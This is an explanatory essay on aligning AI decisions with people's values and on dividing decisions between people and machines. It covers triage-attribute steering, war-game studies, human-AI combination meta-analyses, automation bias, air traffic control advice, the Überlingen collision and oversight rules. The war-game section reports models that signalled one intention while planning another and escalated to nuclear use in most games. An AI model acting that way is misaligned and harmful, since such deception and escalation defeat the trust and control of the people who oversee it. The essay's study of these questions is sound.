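| Protocol focus | Sticks to the rules even when that seems wasteful | 3 |
| Fairness | Ignores group membership, status and friendship | 6 |
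| Risk aversion | Accepts a somewhat worse average for less variation | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stays with the current patient | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favours patients who behaved well | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people | 21 |

The researchers gave four small open models instructions describing the target attribute, for example what high fairness means and how a fair person behaves. They also used voting, with each model answering five times with the target description and five times with its opposite. Each answer under the opposite description counted as a vote against the choice it gave.

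Suppose the target is high fairness. With the fair description, the model picks choice A three times and B twice. With the unfair description, it picks A four times and B once. A scores 3 − 4 = −1 and B scores 2 − 1 = +1, so the system picks B, although the model picked A more often even when told to be fair. The vote selects the choice that the instruction made more likely, which is a clever way to detect the instruction's effect but an odd basis for a decision about a patient.

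The best results came from Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023. The figures are averages over the six attributes:

| Instructions | Matched the "high" label | Matched the "low" label |
|---|---|---|
| No target attribute | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Description of the target | 79.6% | 76.1% |
| Description and voting | 83.0% | 86.4% |

Five votes without the five opposing votes did no better than a single answer, so the gain came from the opposing votes. The method failed with Falcon 7B, which matched fewer than half of the labels even with voting. Each attribute counts equally in the average, so the three scenarios on protocol have as much weight as the 21 on utilitarianism.

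The task is still not trivial for newer models. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) gave four of them a description of the target without the voting, and the models averaged between 65.7% and 75.3%. A model with 70 billion parameters did no better than one with 7 billion. The larger version of Kaleido, a model that rates how far a value supports or opposes an action, reached 82.6%.

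Steering can change a model's decision. In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without a steering target, the model treated the thief first because of his injuries. When instructed to value moral desert, it treated the other person first and cited that person's "moral merit".

### What a matching choice leaves unproved

In these studies, a match means the model picked the choice its instructions called for, according to the scenario author's label. Hu and colleagues left comparison with human decision-makers to future work. In *DecisionFlow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report "frequent alignment errors" in the original 62 scenarios, which they revised and expanded to 200.

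One of the original scenarios shows that a label can leave out much of what a choice involves. A medic at a field hospital has six casualties and an inexperienced assistant. She can treat three patients herself, giving them a high chance of survival, and leave the other three with a low chance. Or she and the assistant can treat all six together, giving each a moderate chance. The dataset labels the first option as the risk-averse choice.

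To see why, suppose a high chance is 90%, a moderate one 50% and a low one 10%, and each patient's survival is independent. Both plans save three people on average. The number of survivors has a standard deviation of 0.7 if the medic splits the patients and 1.2 if she doesn't, so a medic who wants to reduce the risk to the total would split them. But a medic who dislikes risk could just as sensibly refuse to leave anyone with a 10% chance, because she is considering the risk to each patient rather than to the total.

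When the researchers prompted Llama 2 to be risk-averse, it chose to split the patients. Its stated reason was that treating everyone together would probably lower overall survival because of errors. That claim isn't in the scenario, but the answer still counts as correct. A medic looking for a colleague who shared her attitude to risk would also want to know whether that colleague had understood the choice.

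Following an instruction is also different from having a value. The same model can be fair in one run and unfair in the next, depending on a few sentences in its instructions. This is useful to a hospital that wants a tool to follow its policy, but it is not evidence that the model cares about fairness. It would also worry Weizenbaum, because somebody still has to choose the instructions and answer for that choice.

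Matching a person's choices doesn't show how a system reached them, either. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 with an older kind of AI that looks up similar past cases and simulates the results. Each system chose insurance plans for three invented people with different attitudes to risk. The two approaches matched the targets about equally well, although they work very differently. A machine and a medic could likewise make similar choices without reasoning alike.

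*DecisionFlow* shows that a system can also combine open-ended reading with optimisation. It has a language model list the possible actions and relevant facts, weight each fact, and discard those with very little weight. The system then adds up the scores and picks the action with the highest total. When GPT-4o answered directly, it matched 88% of the high labels but only 22% of the low ones. With the explicit scoring, it matched 90.5% of the high labels and 68% of the low ones. Human checkers found it more reliable at extracting the facts than at scoring them, and Solove and Matsumi want people to decide how much a fact should count.

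### Language models in war games

War games have no correct answers either, but they let researchers compare language models with real experts. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparter and colleagues had 214 national security experts play teams of American advisers in a fictional crisis with China, then had language models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation simulate the same teams.

The models and the humans made fairly similar choices overall but differed greatly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the models simulated a discussion among the advisers, the advisers agreed far too easily. The models' choices also did not differ significantly when the researchers described the players as pacifists rather than as aggressive sociopaths. Real pacifists would presumably have played differently, so the models were missing something about how character affects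 a choice.

Developers have long since replaced those models, and the study is now mainly of historical interest. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three much stronger models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. They reasoned about what their opponents believed, and sometimes signalled one intention while planning another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games. No model surrendered or gave way to its opponent, although the models sometimes reduced the violence.

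Payne's results suggest that language models can reason about other minds, as far as behaviour can show this. They also suggest that knowing a great deal about nuclear strategy doesn't bring the horror that has helped keep leaders from using nuclear weapons since 1945. Smith could fairly call this reckoning without concern.

Payne's study doesn't support much more than that, because no human teams played the same games, and people take risks in a game that they wouldn't take with real cities. The models' behaviour also depended on the set-up. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. If a deadline can change its behaviour that much, different training or instructions probably can too, so the escalation looks like a fault that developers could reduce. Reducing it wouldn't settle whether a machine should have the authority to launch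 a missile, which is a question about the machine's standing to make that decision and a matter for the rules on human control.

### Whether people want human-like reasoning

Keswani and colleagues argue that, when the stakes are high, some people will trust a machine to act for them only if it reasons as they would. They surveyed 150 Americans in 2026 and analysed 142 of the responses. Participants read about three equally accurate kinds of AI. One couldn't explain how it reached its output. Another explained itself accurately, but its reasoning could feel foreign. The third explained itself accurately and reasoned like "a thoughtful, informed person".

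Most respondents (86.6%) said they could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the human-like system. That is very easy to agree to, so their answers about 16 particular uses are more informative. A statistically significant majority preferred human-like reasoning in five of them, including advice on a moral dilemma, the allocation of scarce medical treatment, bail and military targeting. People were most likely to have no preference when the use was predicting the weather or scheduling meetings.

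The wording probably favoured the human-like system, since "thoughtful" and "informed" are compliments and "foreign" is not. A fairer description might have mentioned that thoughtful people also get tired and contradict themselves. The sample was also small and entirely American.

Participants also rated how much various qualities would increase their trust, on a scale from 0 to 5, for low-stakes and high-stakes uses. Every quality mattered more when the stakes were high, but by different amounts:

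| Quality | Extra importance when stakes are high |
|---|---|
| A clear explanation | 0.80 |
| Correction of systematic errors or biases | 0.76 |
| Accuracy and reliability | 0.65 |
| A strategy that people can adjust | 0.55 |
| Deciding as the participant would want | 0.37 |

Similarity to the participant's own decisions rose the least. People seem to want a system that agrees with them and corrects their mistakes, but it can't always do both.

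Other research that Keswani and colleagues cite suggests that people will delegate decisions to someone whose judgment doesn't closely match their own. Military medics were willing to hand triage decisions to colleagues with a different tolerance for personal risk, as long as it fell within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions often refused to delegate to someone who favoured his own group. A machine may therefore need to stay within certain limits more than it needs to copy anyone's reasoning.

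These preferences aren't evidence that human-like systems decide better, because the survey told people that all three systems were equally accurate. For the same reason, the answers can't show how many extra errors people would accept in return for familiar reasoning. A preference for human-like systems can still be reasonable. A doctor who can follow a system's reasoning may be able to see when it doesn't fit her patient. The preference could also be a matter of respect, since some people want a decision about their life to rest on reasons they recognise.

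Familiar reasoning also has a drawback, because a system that reasons like the doctor may make the same mistakes. Suppose a doctor and a machine each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly for 20 of every 100 patients. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only 4 patients, and their answers will differ for another 32, which warns the doctor to look again. If the machine's reasoning is so close to hers that it makes exactly her errors, she might well find it easier to trust, but both will be wrong about the same 20 patients and no disagreement will warn her.

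## Who decides when people and models work together

A doctor who disagrees with a machine gains from the disagreement only if she can tell which of them is right. In most experiments on people and AI, the person sees the machine's answer and then makes the final decision. On average, these pairs do worse than the better of the two working alone.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI system alone and the two together. Some counted errors and others graded quality, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

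g = J × (average with the combination − average with the comparison) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores usually vary, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for overestimated differences in small experiments. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means scores are about 2.3 points lower.

| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | +0.64 |
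| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something open-ended | +0.19 |

AI usually helped people, but an organisation that cared only about the measured result would usually have done better using the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, though the difference in results between creative tasks and decision tasks probably isn't.

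Three tasks in one of these experiments help explain the pattern, because the AI was equally accurate on each. Vaccaro and colleagues give the results for two of them, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. The last three rows below are estimates that assume the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, and that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it.

| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
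|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Together | 69% | 90% |
| Cases where only one of the two is right | 48% | 36% |
| Share of those cases that people settled correctly | 60% | 86% |
| Share they would settle correctly by always backing the better of the two | 69% | 61% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine. People who were good at identifying birds also seemed to know when to doubt themselves, while those judging hotel reviews would have done better to follow the AI every time. This is a problem for a hospital that keeps a doctor in charge because its model is now more accurate than she is, since human-AI pairs lost the most performance in such cases.

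Researchers have put a lot of effort into showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer. Neither made a significant difference on average. Dividing up the task might work better, but only three of the experiments assigned separate parts to the person and the AI in advance. Those showed a small gain that could easily be due to chance.

The results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular control room. Many participants were students or people doing online piecework. The collection also leaves out tasks that neither a person nor a machine can do alone, where combining the two would help most.

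The newest experiments in the collection looked more promising. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they used only the studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same group, puts the combination's advantage over people alone at 0.53, across 1,955 results. Only 171 of those results also tested the AI alone, and in these the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI by 0.35. The margins of error overlap with the earlier ones, so this isn't clear evidence that combinations now do worse than before, but the shortfall has persisted as AI has improved.

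A reasonable objection to these findings is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that most of the research didn't tell participants how their decisions had turned out. Studies that did had somewhat better results, though the difference is tentative. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that skill depends on feedback.

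### Following too readily and refusing too often

A person who makes the final decision may accept a model's bad advice because of automation bias, or reject its good advice because of algorithm aversion.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested the first with 27 radiologists. Each radiologist put breast X-rays into standard categories of suspicion, with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten images were all correct. For the next 40, the researchers made 12 of them wrong. The radiologists chose the correct category this often:

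| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without help. Radiologists would also soon stop trusting a real system that was wrong about 30% of images. A system that is wrong about 2% of them might be harder to guard against, because radiologists would get so little practice at catching its mistakes.

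Algorithm aversion got its name from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it has beaten a human forecaster. Some people reject an algorithm before seeing it make any mistakes. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) asked 143 German students to imagine running a business and to choose whether an algorithm or a human expert would provide its service. The algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and the expert 60%. The students drew a card from a pack with their chosen provider's odds and won €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the human cost them 40 cents on average.

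Each student saw one of six versions. The odds and the money never changed, but the service did.

| Service | Students who refused the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Assessing criminal case files | 54.5% |
| Driving | 48.0% |
| Reading MRI scans | 45.8% |
| Choosing recipes | 39.1% |
| Matching people for dates | 25.0% |
| Forecasting the weather | 24.0% |

For the three high-stakes services, 49.3% of participants refused the algorithm, compared with 29.2% for the other three. Filiz and colleagues had expected people to think harder and refuse less often when more was at stake. They call the result a tragedy because people rejected the option with better odds most often when failure would do the most harm.

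That may be too harsh on the students. Nobody's liberty depended on the cards, and a student might reasonably think that a defendant is owed a human reader even if accuracy suffers. The experiment can't separate that belief from a mistake about the odds. Earlier studies also had mixed results on whether higher stakes increase aversion to algorithms. The finding is good evidence that the subject of a decision affects people's willingness to use an algorithm, but weaker evidence about what a doctor would do with a real scan.

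Training people to work with a model is difficult because they can either accept its bad advice or reject its good advice. If a hospital warns its radiologists about automation bias, they may accept less bad advice but also reject more good advice. Telling people to trust a system more, or less, doesn't help them distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Advice that sounds like the controller

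Air traffic controllers usually have more than one safe way to keep aircraft apart. If two aircraft are on crossing courses, a controller can turn either one left or right, or change its speed. Researchers wondered whether controllers reject computer advice because it is bad or because they would have resolved the conflict differently.

*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports a test of this with 16 professional controllers, and *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the set-up in full. The controllers first solved a series of conflicts by hand in a simulator. About three weeks later they solved them again with advice they thought was automated. No algorithm produced the advice. Half of it replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's different but workable one. The researchers had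 rotated the map and renamed its entry and exit points, and the controllers reported that they hadn't recognised their own solutions.

They accepted 75.0% of the advice based on their own solutions and 56.6% of the advice based on a colleague's. They also answered about a second faster when the solution was their own. Both kinds of advice would have kept the aircraft apart, so the two differed mostly in style.

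The controllers also accepted more of the advice in heavy traffic (74.6%) than in light traffic (57.0%). Westin suspects that they were checking it less thoroughly when busy, rather than making sensible use of help. If so, acceptance would be a poor measure of how well a person and a machine work together.

Oddly, controllers turned down a quarter of their own solutions. Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for the reason in a follow-up with five experienced controllers and nine trainees, reported in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. Controllers may be biased against machines, the display may not have made the advice clear, or controllers may not always solve the same problem the same way.

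To test for bias, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a human controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, so the test could show almost no difference in acceptance between the two sources. Two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. In a questionnaire, the controllers rated the "human" solutions as a little safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same. The trainees tested a more informative display, which was easier to understand but didn't change how much advice they accepted.

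Inconsistency remains a plausible explanation, though the follow-up was too small to confirm it or rule it out. All 14 controllers solved a repeated conflict in a similar way at least three times out of four, but only under a loose definition of similarity. Westin found that controllers were fairly consistent about broad choices, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of the other or behind it, but inconsistent about details such as the exact angle of a turn. A controller who rejected her own solution may have been rejecting a detail that she wouldn't have chosen that day.

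A later project replaced the trick with real machine learning. Its two main trials took place in simulators in Italy and Sweden, although *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) calls them field studies. That paper gives the number of controllers as 35 in one place and 36 in another, while *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) reports 34, with usable data from 32.

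The controllers received three kinds of advice. One matched their own habits, another matched the group's, and the third came from a program that minimised detours while keeping aircraft apart. The researchers had too little data to train a stable model of each controller, so they inferred each person's habits from patterns in their earlier solutions.

This time, the benefit of personal advice was inconsistent. In one Swedish scenario, controllers agreed with the personal and group advice much more than with the optimised advice. In one Italian scenario, they preferred the optimised advice to both. However, the optimiser aimed to keep the aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart in Italy and about 10.5 in Sweden. Controllers generally responded better when the advised distance was close to the one they liked to leave, so letting each controller set that distance might provide most of the benefit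 of personal advice.

Explaining the advice more fully had no overall effect, though controllers sometimes agreed with it less. Westin and colleagues think the extra detail helped controllers see that the system was aiming for a distance they didn't like. If so, the explanation gave them a better basis for refusing, which is useful when the advice is bad but a nuisance when it differs from their own approach only in style.

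Advice tailored to a controller would repeat that controller's bad habits, and the controller would probably accept it quickly. Cocchioni and colleagues therefore recommend that systems look for the best solution and adjust it to the individual only where that is safe. They also want controllers to be able to alter any advice, because a person responsible for the outcome needs the authority to affect it. They think this is worth a slight loss of performance, but the trials didn't test that.

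### What an optimiser leaves untidy

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has found it hard to write controllers' preferences into an optimiser's objective. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* that a sector boundary is simple to express in mathematics, but controllers also expect standard flows, tidy headings and manoeuvres that look natural. An optimiser often satisfies every written constraint with a path that looks erratic and that a controller would struggle to describe over the radio. They give these points as background and don't test them.

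In an invented example, one solution needs a single turn and adds 4 miles to a flight, while another needs five small turns and adds 3. A program that minimises distance picks the five turns. If the designers add a penalty of half a mile for each instruction, the totals become 4.5 and 5.5, and the program picks the single turn. But the same penalty will stop it from giving a second instruction that saves 0.4 miles, even where every controller would give one to keep the traffic in its usual pattern. The designers can add an exception for that case, but they will then need another exception for a different case.

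Kent and colleagues avoid some of this by restricting the choices instead of scoring them. On fixed routes, their program, Agent Mallard, picks from a ranked list of manoeuvres that controllers already use. It simulates each plan before adopting it, including what would happen if the radio failed and the aircraft carried on for 15 minutes without new instructions. So far the team has only preliminary results from simplified situations.

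Other Bluebird researchers put two programs, Falcon and Hawk, through part of the course that NATS gives to new trainees (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*). Falcon is an optimiser, and Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts. The programs took three half-hour exams that they hadn't seen before. Instructors watched and wrote reports, and an assessor made the final decision. The team revised Hawk after the first round and tested it again.

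| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Controlling | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Planning | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Coordination | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Coordination means handing each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and height. Falcon passed because its designers had made this a constraint, but it did worse at skills that nobody had managed to write down as precisely.

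Trainees must *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller said nothing more. Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through the height of another. A controller can clear it to a level 1,000 feet below the other until they have passed, or let it climb and plan to turn it in two minutes. Both plans may work, but only the first still works if the radio fails. The assessor found that Hawk failed to ensure separation six times and gave one unsafe instruction. Counting only losses of separation would have missed these failures, because neither program let aircraft get too close.

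The marking may favour programs that behave like people. Hawk's rules came from instructors' methods, and instructors judged the result, so a safe but unfamiliar technique could have lost marks under "controlling". The instructors agreed with one another reasonably well, though, and were as consistent in marking the programs as in marking human trainees. The exams covered only the basic course and left out talking to pilots, so a program that passed in every row would still be far from qualifying for a licence. The results don't show how a newer optimiser would do, because Carvell and colleagues retested only Hawk.

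Hawk's improvement suggests a practical way for people to set a program's aims. The instructors pointed out that Hawk made short-term plans without considering the bigger picture, and the engineers changed it to look for conflicts earlier. The instructors didn't have to assign a weight to good planning.

### Überlingen

In some operations, the person must defer to the machine. The clearest case is the predecessor of ACAS X, which warns pilots of an imminent collision. When two aircraft get dangerously close, their systems exchange signals and instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

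On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and maintenance had disabled part of his equipment, including a visual warning of conflicts. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds after he began speaking, the planes' collision-avoidance systems issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

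The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the system's instruction was to climb. But the crew kept descending, and the controller, who didn't know about either system's instruction, told them again to hurry down. The Boeing's crew obeyed their system and descended too. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

In their 2004 report on the accident, the German investigators blamed the late warning and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending against the system's instruction. They also blamed the rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory about what a crew should do when the controller and the system disagreed. Given those rules, the Tupolev's pilots weren't reckless to obey the controller.

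The controller's instruction would probably have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev would have passed beneath it. The crews would probably also have avoided the collision if both had followed their systems. They died because one crew followed the controller and the other followed its system, so the operation needed a rule that everyone would apply in the same way.

The machine was the better choice for that rule because it coordinates the two aircraft directly, whereas a controller has to notice the conflict, speak to one crew and hope that the other does what he expects. He may also be unable to see what instructions the pilots have received from the systems. International rules now require pilots to follow the system even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports that he is following it, the controller must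 stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the danger has passed.

This priority covers less than a minute of a flight. The controller still decides the route and spacing for the rest of the flight, when there is time to consider factors the system does not take into account.

### Dividing the decision

Most systems in these experiments advise a person, who makes the decision. This suits cases where the person has relevant information that the model lacks, and time to use it. The arrangement can lower accuracy if the person departs from good advice too often, as with the bail judges who overrode a score.

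A milder version lets the machine act unless the person objects. Westin tested both arrangements with the 16 controllers. In half the runs, the advice took effect only if the controller approved it, and in the other half it took effect after 15 seconds unless the controller vetoed it. He detected no difference, but the controllers nearly always answered within the time limit, so the two arrangements were almost the same in practice. The difference would matter much more to someone who was busy elsewhere or asleep.

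Another arrangement has the **model decide and pass on the hard cases**. Its success depends on whether the model can tell which cases are hard. Suppose there are 800 easy cases and 200 hard ones:

| | Right on easy cases | Right on hard cases | Total right, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 95% | 60% | 880 |
| Person alone | 85% | 75% | 830 |
| Model passes on the 200 hard cases | 95% (model) | 75% (person) | 910 |
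| Model passes on 200 cases at random | a mixture | a mixture | 870 |

Passing cases to a person adds 30 correct answers if the model can reliably identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, but loses 10 if it can't. An overconfident model would keep many of the cases it most needs to pass on.

The person's skill can also fade. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the easy work and leave the operator with whatever they couldn't automate. The operator then faces the hardest cases with less practice than before. A hospital could give the person some ordinary cases too, which would slightly lower the accuracy in the table above but maintain the skill needed to judge the rest. Handing a case to a person also takes time, and a pilot who gets control back with ten seconds left may be worse off than if he had been flying all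 along.

In a third arrangement, people set the aims and the model makes the individual decisions. The UK's liver scheme works largely this way. People can think about the aims without hurrying, and the same aims apply to every patient. But a mistake in the aims also affects every patient, and the people who set them may not be there to notice. Someone has to review the results regularly and have the power to change the aims, because otherwise people have no say in the decisions after the aims are first set.

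Operations can combine these arrangements. In aviation, committees set the aims of the collision-avoidance system, controllers make most decisions before any danger arises, and the system takes priority in the last seconds.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In proportion to the risk, the people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it. Under the article, they should also stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight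 to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that rank emergency calls or sort emergency patients. The Act handles aviation mostly through the EU's separate aviation rules, and it excludes systems used only for military purposes.

Organisations don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that entered into force in July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

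The radiologists in the mammography experiment could have rejected every wrong suggestion, but they still followed many of them. A hospital that wants effective oversight therefore has to both let its staff reject the system's advice and measure how often they catch its mistakes, for example by including known errors in training cases.

The US Department of Defense issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use a weapon that then selects its own targets. The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review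 most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

The department can change this policy without a vote in Congress, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording in late 2026 should check that it still applies. The 2023 text exempts some defensive weapons from the senior review, including those that protect bases and crewed ships from attacks that come very fast or in large numbers. An operator must supervise these weapons and be able to stop them, but doesn't have to approve each interception, because a missile might hit the ship before he could do so.
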